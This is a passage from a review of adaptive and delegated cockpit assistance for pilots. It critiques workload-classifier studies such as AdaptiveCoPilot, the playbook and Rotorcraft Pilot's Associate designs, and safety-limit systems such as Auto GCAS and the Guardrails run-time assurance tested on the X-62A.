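The working memory result is the best evidence for adaptation. Random guidance did worse than the checklist alone on this measure, so the gain cannot have come just from giving pilots more guidance. But random guidance did better than adaptive guidance on perception. Wen and colleagues found that the language model consistently confused perception with attention and struggled to choose suitable help for either.

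The system's own classifiers supplied the "optimal" labels, so the gains show that the help changed the signal the system was tracking, but it may not have helped the pilot. The p-values, all below 0.001, also look much lower than a sample of eight pilots can justify. The classifiers produce ten labels a second from overlapping windows, so neighbouring labels are nearly identical. The standard errors are so small that the analysis must have counted thousands of these labels in each condition as separate observations.

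Wen and colleagues report an error rate ratio of 0.644 (p = 0.023) for "adaptive vs baseline". Taken literally, this would mean that pilots made about 36% fewer errors with adaptive guidance, but Wen and colleagues interpret it as the opposite, fewer errors with the checklist alone.

They are probably right. Their other coefficients describe the baseline relative to the adaptive condition, and the error ratio probably follows the same pattern. The caption of their error chart also describes a slight decrease in the baseline. If so, pilots made about 1.55 times as many errors with adaptive guidance (1 divided by 0.644). The difference may not be very robust, since Wen and colleagues also describe the plotted error rates as similar across conditions.

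Average completion times were lower with adaptive guidance, but the difference could easily be chance. The statistics therefore do not support the claim, made in both the abstract and the conclusion, that the system sped up the task. Causse and colleagues repeat this claim in their review.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the pilots became complacent. Following the cues may have kept their memory load comfortable while they checked their own work less carefully. If so, an assistant could keep a pilot in an "optimal" state and still make the flight less safe. Pilot errors are therefore a better test of such a system than the pilot's mental state.

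The pilots mostly liked the system. Two professional Black Hawk pilots thought it would suit trainees, but said experienced crews would not use it in normal operations. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) describes a later system designed for training.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Wen and colleagues rely on McKendrick and colleagues for the claim that their classifiers work well across people and tasks. The earlier study used fNIRS recordings from 33 employees of the defence company Northrop Grumman doing memory tasks. In one task, they had to find a target using one to ten rules they kept in mind.

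McKendrick and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which moments counted as overload. The simplest used the difficulty of the task. Another used a Rasch model, which estimates each person's chance of success at each level of difficulty, so the point of overload can differ from person to person. In the fitted model, a typical person's chance of success falls from about 95% with one rule to about 13% with ten.

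They scored the classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC). This is roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of a state above a random example of something else, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and elastic net, a form of regression.

| Test | Random forest, personal labels | Random forest, difficulty labels | Elastic net, personal labels |
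|---|---|---|---|
| People already in the training data | 0.91–0.92 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.69–0.77 |
| New people, same task | 0.81–0.82 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.45–0.53 |
| The other memory task | 0.78–0.80 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.49–0.57 |

The random forest with personal labels did well on new people, though there were only three for each task. With difficulty labels, the same method scored well on people it had already seen but did no better than guessing on new people, so an impressive score from a single group can be very misleading.

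These results may not apply to AdaptiveCoPilot, which used a type of regression that McKendrick and colleagues did not test. The regression they did test, with the same personal labels, was about as accurate as guessing when applied to new people. Both of their tasks tested memory, but AdaptiveCoPilot is also meant to classify attention and perception. This may partly explain why only AdaptiveCoPilot's working memory results clearly favoured adaptation.

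The signal itself is also ambiguous. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which prefrontal activity rose as people became busier, then weakened once the task exceeded their capacity. A middling reading could therefore come from a pilot who is coping well or from one who is past their limit, and the assistant should respond very differently in each case.

### Results from simulators and aircraft

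Studies of simulated flight report fairly high accuracy in classifying pilots' mental states with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* cites one system that was right 82.6% of the time in tests across pilots. Another averaged 86% at separating normal, low and high workload in ten pilots. A third reached 75% on four states, including fatigue and distraction, in seven pilots. Guessing among four equally common states would be right 25% of the time, so these systems do perform better than chance.

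Workload classifiers may detect the difficulty of the task more than the strain on the pilot, because researchers usually make a task easy or hard and train the classifier to tell the two apart. *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own labels, and warns that a wrong classification could lead to an inappropriate intervention or a missed one. Zhou, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive load recognition in simulated flight missions*, criticise the usual reliance on simple tasks such as arithmetic, and instead recorded 36 people at three levels of workload in simulated flight.

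The extra noise in real aircraft, compared with laboratories, may not be the main obstacle to adapting help this way. *Detection and Estimation of Working Memory States and Cognitive Functions* summarises a study by Gateau and colleagues in which fNIRS separated two levels of a memory task about equally well in a simulator and in a real aircraft. But workload tended to be higher in the real aircraft, so a threshold set in a simulator might trigger help too often in the air.

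The equipment has also become more practical. In 2005, a US Navy official complained to Adams that the sensors took a long time to prepare and that most needed gel. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, recorded 22 pilots in real flight with just six dry electrodes. But *Adaptive Cockpit*, a technology roadmap by Bertucci and Carey, still rates both EEG and eye tracking as "Promising, but Obtrusive".

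Heart sensors are easier to wear. *Pilot mental workload analysis in the A320 traffic pattern* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used heart rate variability to classify workload from takeoff to landing in a simulator. But variability is calculated over many heartbeats, so it responds slowly to a sudden problem.

### Changes between tasks, people and days

A signal that predicts workload well in one task can be much weaker in another. *REVELIO* (2025), which did not study flying, compared body signals and eye tracking across several activities. Pupil size predicted workload well in a memory task, with an AUC of 0.80, but its AUC was only 0.65 in driving, where eye movements reached 0.78. Models trained on one activity were less accurate on others, and their confidence estimates were less reliable. Unreliable confidence estimates matter for an assistant that intervenes when the estimated probability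 of pilot overload passes a threshold.

Better models may reduce the effect of differences between people on workload estimates. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) tested models pretrained on brain recordings. One of them, LaBraM, estimated workload across people better than earlier methods, even with a simple classifier on top. This could spare each pilot a long calibration, but it does not by itself ensure that estimates developed on laboratory tasks will work in flight.

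It is less clear how accurate classifiers remain from one day to the next. McKendrick and colleagues tested new people and a new task, but not the same people on another day. AdaptiveCoPilot has pilots do a short calibration before they start, watching a cross move around a bow-tie shape. This gives the system a fresh baseline, but it may not stay valid for long.

*Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues, 2026) found that student pilots' heart rates rose briefly in demanding phases of real training flights, while their skin conductance and skin temperature climbed steadily across flights. The students also reported more exhaustion after flying. An assistant that treated high skin conductance as a sign of immediate overload could offer more and more help to pilots who were simply tired.

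### Delay and false alerts

AdaptiveCoPilot updates its labels ten times a second, but it cannot detect changes that quickly. Its filter removes anything that varies faster than about once every eight seconds, and each label draws on ten seconds of data. Blood oxygen also lags behind the brain activity that changes it. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute loses almost 120 feet in ten seconds. If the pilot became overloaded at 900 feet on the fast approach, the aircraft could be below 800 feet before the signal clearly showed it.

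Some brain signals are much faster. The P300 is an electrical response that follows a noticeable event within a fraction of a second. *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States* describes simulator studies in which the response was weaker and came later during difficult manoeuvres, though findings differ between studies. Experimenters typically produce it by playing a series of sounds with an occasional odd one. In a cockpit, those sounds would compete with the radio, so taking the measurement could itself increase the pilot's workload.

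Detectors also have to be very accurate if overload is rare. Bertucci and Carey set a target of 90% accuracy in detecting stress and high workload, with false positives below 5%. Suppose a pilot is overloaded for 5% of a one-hour flight and the assistant checks every ten seconds. The pilot would be overloaded at 18 of the 360 checks. A detector that roughly met the target, catching 90% of those and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, would raise about 16 correct flags and 17 false ones, so about half its flags would be wrong.

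### Combining the signals with context

Supporters of this approach reasonably reply that no assistant needs to rely on one weak signal. In *REVELIO*, combining body signals with eye tracking beat a single input in 61 of 64 comparisons. An assistant can also check the signals against what is happening in the flight. Causse and colleagues describe work by Schwerd and Schulte (2024), who added flight data to gaze-triggered alerts and substantially reduced the unnecessary ones. CODA, an assistant for air traffic controllers in the same review, also combines body signals with the amount of traffic.

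COGPIT's designers had the same idea. An aircraft that is nose-down and accelerating may be in a deliberate dive, and a pilot calmly studying a map is not alarming by itself. Together, these facts suggest that the pilot has not noticed the dive.

But if context can make up for poor body signals, the assistant may not need those signals at all. Adams describes an alternative that needs no brain or heart sensors, in which the software compares how quickly the pilot is completing tasks with the best rate for that situation. A fair test would give two assistants the same information about the flight and the task, but give only one of them the body signals as well.

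The AdaptiveCoPilot trial did not make this comparison. In the adaptive condition, the language model had the workload labels as well as the pilot's task and gaze, while the random condition used none of these to choose its cues. Even the gain in working memory could have come from cues that better matched the task. Running the same language model without the brain data would have helped to settle this.

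Body signals are most likely to add useful information when a task model has little data. A pilot who has lost consciousness stops acting and speaking, and heart and brain signals could help confirm the cause before the assistant takes control. Body signals could also help detect fatigue, which builds up over hours, so a ten-second delay would do no harm. The assistant could use even a rough estimate of fatigue to lower the predicted workload at which it offers help.

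## The case for letting the pilot set the terms of help

An assistant that offered more help whenever it classified the pilot as tired would behave differently on the last flight of the day than on the first. The pilot would have to keep track of the assistant as well as the aircraft. To avoid this, some researchers want pilots to decide, in advance or on request, what the assistant may do.

Some pilots want this kind of control too. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, reports interviews with four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. One wanted to be involved "before my aircraft does anything automatically", so that he could step in. Another had objected when engineers on a project planned to stop the aircraft from entering forbidden areas, because the mission might be inside one. The four worried less about poor explanations than about assistants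 that misread the situation. A pilot then has to dismiss an inappropriate alert or supply the missing information, possibly at a busy moment.

### Delegation and the playbook

This approach is modelled on how people delegate work to each other. A captain can ask a first officer to prepare a diversion without listing the steps, or choose the airport and route and delegate only the fuel calculation. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed that people should be able to direct automation just as flexibly. They argued that this would improve people's awareness of the situation, balance their workload and help them use automation more accurately.

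Their "playbook" borrows from team sports, in which a coach calls a play by name and trained players work out the details. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype for planning combat drone missions. The operator picks a play such as "airfield denial", then supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software's task model already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, so its planner can fill in the rest. The planner reports if the plan is impossible, for instance because the target is too far away for the fuel on board. An operator could plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify much more of the plan by hand.

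Miller lists five kinds of instruction, which a supervisor can combine:

- a goal to achieve
- a plan to follow
- actions or situations to avoid
- actions or situations that the plan must include
- a policy, which states how good or bad different outcomes would be

A policy is especially useful for instructions that a pilot gives long before the event, because it can cover situations that nobody foresaw.

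The pilot also has to decide how much authority to delegate with each task. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) sets out seven levels, and the table applies them to a go-around from the fast approach described earlier.

| Authority | What the assistant could do about a go-around |
|---|---|
| Full | Fly it without having to report anything |
| Inform | Fly it and report it, with no way for the pilot to stop it |
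| Override | Fly it and report it, unless the pilot steps in |
| Approval | Propose it, and fly it only once the pilot agrees |
| Recommend | Suggest it, leaving the pilot to decide whether to do it and who flies it |
| Monitor | Comment on what the pilot is already planning or doing |
| None | Nothing |

A pilot might set different levels for different tasks, giving the assistant full authority to tune the radios but letting it only recommend a go-around. Miller cautions that "override" protects the supervisor only if there is enough time to step in, and that intervening late could itself destabilise the system.

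Delegation could also reduce how much a pilot has to monitor. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that nobody can follow everything automation does and still save effort, so what the person delegated should determine what the automation reports. For example, if a pilot has approved a route around a storm, the assistant could stay quiet until it can no longer keep to that route.

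The drone playbook was a tool for planning missions on the ground, where the operator has time to work through menus. A pilot on approach doesn't have that time, so the idea needs testing in a cockpit.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army had already built a cockpit system with several of these features. Its five-year, $80 million Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme developed an associate system for a future two-person attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how the system managed the cockpit and what pilots thought of it.

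Like the Munich assistant, the system relied on a model of the crew's tasks. Its model, called a task network, also included alternative ways of doing each task. Before takeoff, a version of the network set out the plan for that mission. During the flight, the system marked tasks as active or complete based on what the pilots did and what happened outside the aircraft.

Crews do not always follow the plan, so another component, the crew intent estimator, compared their actions with the plan. Suppose soldiers fire rifles at the helicopter and its sensors can't detect the shots. If the pilot starts evasive manoeuvres, swings a weapon round and makes a radio call, the estimator can infer that the crew has met an enemy. It then changes the list of active tasks to match.

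Each pilot could see these estimates on four small buttons with text displays. One showed the current phase of the mission, and the others showed the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the system. The pilot could press a button to replace a wrong estimate. Brand and Schulte's pilots did not clearly understand the type of help in about a fifth of cases, and a display like this might have made it clearer.

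Whenever the active tasks changed, the system worked out a new layout for the displays. It had four ways to change them:

- **Page selection.** Each pilot had three main screens. When the crew decided to attack, for example, a weapons page could replace the copilot's flight page.
- **Symbol selection.** When a threat appeared, the map dropped route markings and showed the enemy's position and the reach of its weapons.
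- **Window placement.** Pop-up windows moved if their usual position would have covered something important.
- **Pan and zoom.** The map showed a wide area for navigation and a close view around a threat.

The system scored possible layouts partly on how much they differed from what pilots expected and how much they disturbed the display. Most recalculations therefore changed nothing the crew could see.

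The design also let the system share out tasks, but only in ways the pilots had approved. A "spot report" to headquarters about an enemy sighting could be a job for the copilot alone, for the automation with the copilot's approval, or for the automation alone. Pilots could authorise any of these and say which they preferred. The system would then weigh that preference against benefits such as a lower workload.

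The associate therefore combined adaptable and adaptive help. Pilots set limits on who could do what and could turn off any display function, but within those limits the displays changed automatically.

### What eight pilots thought of it

Four crews of two flew the system in a Boeing simulator in February and March 1998, after each pilot had trained for about 25 hours. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half with the associate and half without it. This was a demanding test of the associate, because the cockpit without it had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment.

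After the full missions, the pilots rated their workload on the NASA-TLX at an average of 57 without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of time pressure fell from 62 to 46 and of effort from 63 to 49. Their NASA-TLX ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly, but in a separate questionnaire they rated themselves over half a point more effective with the associate on a five-point scale.

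Three of the four display functions passed the acceptance mark, an average usefulness rating of 3.5 out of 5. Pilots corrected or overrode the functions between "seldom" and "now and then", and said the system sometimes inferred that they were responding to an enemy when they meant to continue past. Even so, they rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness and described the system as almost always predictable. Miller suggests that this predictability and the buttons may have helped pilots tolerate the system's mistakes.

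All eight pilots left every display function on throughout their full missions, although they could have switched any of them off. This supports the associate and somewhat weakens the case against changes pilots didn't ask for. The pilots accepted displays that rearranged themselves, which suggests that predictable changes may not be much of a burden. Being able to refuse the changes may have made them more acceptable, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because every pilot had that option.

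The trial has other limits. The version with the associate also included six planners, for jobs such as choosing routes and managing sensors, so the display functions may account for only part of the fall in workload. The intent estimator worked for just one task, responding to contact with an enemy. Most importantly, the developers left out automatic task allocation because they ran short of time and money, so the trial did not test pre-approved task sharing, the part of the design closest to delegation.

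### Showing a crew its own workload

An assistant can also tell pilots about their workload and let them decide what to do about it. *The Crew Workload Manager* (Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues, 2011) describes a Honeywell design for this. Some airlines already ask pilots to tell each other how busy they are, with phrases such as "I'm red – how about you?" But an overloaded pilot may not want to admit it, and the other pilot may be too busy to notice. The designers hoped that both pilots would accept a neutral display as an "honest broker".

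The display has a line down the middle, with one pilot's workload on each side. Each pilot's band widens as their workload rises, and the display keeps a five-minute history. The tested version also showed a text message when one pilot's workload was high and the other's was low, because handing over a task is most likely to help then. The crew then decided whether to share any work.

*Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback to Drive Adaptive Task Sharing* (Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach with six men in an Airbus A320 simulator. Only one had a pilot's licence, and they did simplified tasks such as tracking a target, watching dials, balancing fuel and answering radio calls. Each worked with a partner who, unknown to him, was part of the research team. The two could exchange only the radio task.

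Each participant did four 15-minute trials, two without the display and then two with it. A script changed the tasks' difficulty every minute and created four periods per trial in which the researchers measured how quickly the participant dealt with an imbalance. If the participant did nothing for 60 seconds, the partner stepped in.

| Measure, per trial | Without the display | With the display |
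|---|---|---|
| Time with unbalanced workload, first division of tasks | 190 seconds | 125 seconds |
| Time with unbalanced workload, second division of tasks | 212 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Correct offers or requests to share | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Unnecessary offers or requests | 0.9 | 1.3 (not a significant difference) |

Participants dealt with imbalances sooner, and the extra display did not significantly affect their performance on the tasks. They ignored the text messages because the graphic already showed them what they needed. This slightly supports giving pilots information they can consult when they choose.

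The main weakness is that the display showed the workload the script was meant to produce, not a measurement of it, so it was close to a perfect sensor. The classifiers in the previous section are much less accurate, and a display that wrongly showed a colleague as overloaded could prompt needless handovers. Every participant also had the display in his last two trials, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although the researchers had given participants long training to prevent this.

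Sharing work between pilots also requires one of them to have spare capacity. The display cannot solve the problem when both are overloaded, and a pilot flying alone would have to hand the task to automation.

### Planning from the pilot's goals

A pilot can also set the terms by stating a goal and letting the assistant look for ways to reach it. Researchers tried this in HAIKU, a European project on AI assistants for aviation that ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*.

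The 2024 paper *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes an assistant for pilots who have to change route or destination because of bad weather. The pilot ranks three goals on a triangle: passenger comfort, the airline's profit and "pilot cognitive comfort", which means preserving the pilot's mental capacity. The assistant then proposes routes and scores each one on all three goals. The display shows safety as a fixed bar at 100%, because the assistant only offers routes that meet the requirements for fuel, crew and aircraft.

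Ranking mental capacity first lets pilots ask for an easier flight without working out which route would provide it, and they can do this before they are overloaded. Unlike in AdaptiveCoPilot, the pilot decides how much workload matters and the assistant does not need to measure it.

Six airline pilots, averaging about 9,000 flight hours, talked through a flight from Marseille to Munich using mock-ups of three assistants. The first offered three routes. The second offered a single route for minor threats and otherwise worked like the first. The third offered two routes, one that spread the losses evenly between the two lower-ranked goals and one that weighed those losses against the gain in the top goal.

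Pilots tended to find the first, simplest assistant the most useful, although Hentati and colleagues had expected the more collaborative ones to improve decisions. The pilots also said they liked having several options. They decided fastest when there was only one route, but the researchers suspect the pilots may have accepted it even when it was not the best for them. A busy pilot who answers quickly may therefore have less real say in the decision.

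Pilots easily understood passenger comfort and profit as goals, but found cognitive comfort harder to assess. A pilot who chooses a goal without knowing how the assistant interprets it has less control than the triangle appears to offer. The study involved six pilots and no working aircraft system, so it shows which features pilots liked, but not whether those features would help them make better decisions in flight.

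### Too busy to ask for help

The main objection to adaptable help is that the pilots who need it most have the least capacity to ask for it. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) also raise this objection in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review.

In 2006, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested this objection in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students kept a moving circle on target while they balanced fuel tanks and watched for failures in an automated system. In one experiment, some students could press a key to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. Each was paired with another student whose tracking was automated at the same moments, but who had no control over it.

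Both groups therefore got the same amount of help at the same times. Yet the students with the key reported a higher workload (73 on the NASA-TLX, compared with 61 for those without it) and were worse at balancing the fuel. Despite this workload, most of them used the automation only about 7% of the time.

This is strong evidence that deciding when to get help takes effort. It also counts against the idea that unrequested changes are a serious burden, since someone else chose when the automation turned on and off for the students without the key.

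In a separate experiment, EEG signals switched the automation, and students reported a workload of 59. They did not perform significantly better than the students with the key. They also did no significantly better on workload or any task than partners who received the same switches regardless of their own brain signals. The experiments therefore provide better evidence against the key than for timing help by brain activity.

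The key was also an unusually poor form of control, because a pilot who turns on an autopilot doesn't have to ask for it again every ten seconds. Students who made more key presses tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the burden of choosing, but these students may have asked for more help because they were struggling.

Other research gives the objection some support. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in industrially relevant settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much an automated system explained did not make them use it more accurately than a fixed setting did. Evidence from aviation is thinner. Vogl and colleagues found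 only 13 studies from the previous decade that had applied adaptive automation in the field.

### Agreeing the terms before the flight

Supporters of delegation can reply that pilots need not make these decisions while busy. COGPIT's pilots agreed to limits on its automation before takeoff, and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate stored pilots' preferences for sharing tasks. Bailey and colleagues tested help on request, so their results are not direct evidence against terms that a pilot sets before the flight.

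This is a good reply, but it answers only part of the objection, because terms set in advance often leave open when the assistant should act. A pilot may authorise the assistant to take over the radio "when I am overloaded", but something still has to detect the overload. For that, the assistant would need a task model or body signals, with all their errors.

Pilots can avoid this problem by tying help to events that are easy to measure. Before the fast approach, for example, the pilot could have asked for a spoken "check speed" at 20 knots above reference speed and an automatic go-around at 500 feet if the aircraft was still too fast. The pilot would then know what to expect. However, like SmartLanding's fixed limits, these rules would not account for what the pilot was already doing.

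Advance agreement is especially useful when a pilot has noticed the speed and is continuing anyway. The Munich rules would give this pilot only a prompt, but before there is any pressure to land, the pilot might be willing to authorise a go-around. It is harder to decide whether the pilot should be able to cancel that authorisation at 500 feet. If so, a pilot determined to land can remove the protection just when it is needed. If not, the AI would follow a decision made at the gate even if the pilot had a good reason to land, such as smoke in the cabin.

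## The case for acting only at a safety limit

Some engineers want the assistant to stay silent during ordinary mistakes, act by itself when an accident is seconds away, and then return control to the pilot. They argue that a pilot may have good reason to break an agreement made at the gate, but hardly ever to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

An assistant that acts only at a safety limit doesn't need a model of the pilot's plan, workload or preferences, because the recovery is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, is distracted or has misjudged a dive. It also rarely speaks, so it rarely competes with the radio for the pilot's attention.

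### Auto GCAS and its three ranked rules

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighter jets. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g, or eight times the normal force of gravity. As the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet, the instructor radioed the student to recover, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to prompts. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet upright, pulled it into a 5 g climb and levelled it off.

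According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system follows three rules, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation, and act only when it has to.
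3. **Prevent collisions.**

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces open-source versions of the system, explains why preventing collisions ranks below avoiding harm and avoiding needless interruptions. If the software cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, an automatic recovery could fly it into the ground, so the system switches itself off. If it keeps interrupting normal flying, pilots will turn it off and lose its protection. The designers therefore accept that the system will fail to prevent some crashes, to reduce harmful or needless interventions.

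### Finding the last moment for a recovery

Auto GCAS has two main parts. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is about to happen, a controller flies an escape manoeuvre. On fighters this is always a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull-up.

How long the system can wait depends on how much height the escape needs. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second. At 5 g, it would lose about 650 feet before levelling out, ignoring the time it takes to roll upright and build up the pull. Each second of delay before that loses another 400 feet. The system can wait until the jet has little more height than the escape requires, by which time a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so.

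At only 2 g, the same escape would take about 2,500 feet, so the system would have to act much earlier, when the pilot might still be in a deliberate dive. A hard pull therefore leads to fewer needless interventions.

Small civil aircraft can't climb as fighters do, but they fly slowly enough to turn tightly. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system therefore chooses among at least three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It can wait to intervene as long as one of these would still work. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report that having several escapes may greatly reduce the g needed. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g, so this reduction is important.

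The evidence for this comes from 53 flights, totaling 61.3 hours, of an experimental system in a small aircraft. The system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software, so they support further development more than immediate use.

Shapiro reports that Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground and takes over if the pilot does nothing. LeClair and colleagues' civil design also alerts the pilot just before it activates. Both prompts come only when a crash is already likely, much later than the prompts in the Munich system.

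### Needless fly-ups and the pilot's override

A false alert from Auto GCAS is an unnecessary automatic pull away from the ground, which engineers call a nuisance fly-up. LeClair and colleagues note that civil pilots often ignore or disable terrain warnings that produce many false alerts, and argue that an automatic system has to produce fewer.

Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depends heavily on this. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system partly because it avoided nuisance fly-ups and because its escape resembled what they would have flown themselves. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree and did not think an activation harmed their reputation, which matters because an embarrassed pilot might be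 tempted to switch it off.

Waiting until the last moment makes it hard to decide whether the pilot should be able to override the escape manoeuvre. According to NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, the original test team let pilots override Auto GCAS at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. The team then found that even a slight override in the wrong direction could send the aircraft through the minimum altitude. A disoriented pilot may well push in the wrong direction, and by then there is no spare height.

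The system in service still has an override, and LeClair and colleagues say a civil version must let the pilot disconnect it and fly manually at once. A separate disconnect button could help, because a disoriented pilot is more likely to pull the stick the wrong way than to press the button by mistake.

### The record so far

Shapiro reports that developers recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups in testing without a failure. The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014. The system made its first save that year, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack, according to Air Force Magazine.

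Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts probably date from around 2019 or soon after, so they may leave out later saves.

A conscious pilot might have recovered unaided in some of these cases, although the system acts so late that the pilot would have had very little time. FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years with the system, which is also strong evidence. Neither figure shows how often Auto GCAS intervenes unnecessarily in everyday flying, which its second rule makes just as important.

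Air forces are still extending the use of automatic ground collision avoidance systems. In *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), the US Air Force describes continuing upgrades to the F-16 version, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to its carrier-based Super Hornet and Growler jets. Taiwan pressed the United States to speed up Taiwan's version after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (自由時報, 2026). Israel's F-16s will also get the system, according to *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026).

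### How Guardrails shares control

Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance, in which a supervisor lets a pilot or controller act freely and corrects commands only when a safety limit is near. The supervisor can also monitor an AI controller too complex to verify fully, because engineers can concentrate on verifying the simpler supervisor.

Auto GCAS takes all the control at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that takes it gradually. It needs three things:

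- **A safety function**, a number that is positive inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, it is the aircraft's height minus the height of the floor. If there are several limits, Guardrails uses the smallest of their values.
- **A backup manoeuvre**, in this case a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without climbing or descending.
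- **A model of the aircraft**, which predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now.

An aircraft 200 feet above the floor in a steep dive has not broken the limit yet but may be unable to avoid breaking it, so current height alone is not enough to tell whether an aircraft is safe. Guardrails therefore predicts the whole backup turn from the aircraft's present state and finds the lowest value of the safety function during the turn. It also checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. The safety margin is the smaller of the two results.

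If the margin is zero or more, the aircraft is in the set of states from which the backup still works. Guardrails then combines the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The blending value λ (lambda) runs from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does. It equals e^(−β × margin), where β sets how sharply the backup takes over as the margin shrinks. If the margin is negative, λ stays at 1.

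### An altitude floor, step by step

Suppose the floor is at 18,700 feet and the pilot keeps pushing the nose down by commanding 0.5 g. The backup commands 2 g to stop the descent. In this shallow dive, the descent steepens at anything much below 1 g and eases at anything much above it. The table uses made-up heights and a β of 0.01 per foot, and assumes the aircraft can complete the turn.

| Current height | Lowest height in the predicted backup turn | Margin | λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
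|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,500 ft | 20,200 ft | 1,500 ft | 0.00 | 0.50 g |
| 19,400 ft | 18,900 ft | 200 ft | 0.14 | 0.70 g |
| 19,150 ft | 18,750 ft | 50 ft | 0.61 | 1.41 g |
| 18,950 ft | 18,700 ft | 0 ft | 1.00 | 2.00 g |

At 20,500 feet, the pilot doesn't notice Guardrails. At 19,400 feet, the aircraft is still 700 feet above the floor, but the backup would use 500 of them. Guardrails therefore begins to weaken the pilot's push. By 19,150 feet, the combined command is reducing the descent even though the pilot is still pushing.

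If the margin reaches zero, the backup flies alone, and its predicted path doesn't go below the floor. This is the basis of the mathematical guarantee that an aircraft starting inside the safe set will stay there. If the pilot pulls up instead, the margin grows, λ falls and the pilot regains control without pressing anything.

The safety guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts the aircraft's motion. Guardrails treats the aircraft as a point mass, ignores wind and simplifies the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. Singletary and colleagues cite work on other robots where simple models gave adequate protection in practice, but that evidence is weaker than a proof for the real aircraft.

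### Fourteen attempts to test the limits

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. They completed 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

In one test, the pilot pulled hard enough to request far more than the 4 g limit. Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model. The team counted every test point as a success despite these small overshoots.

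In another, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from the ceiling, λ quickly dropped to zero.

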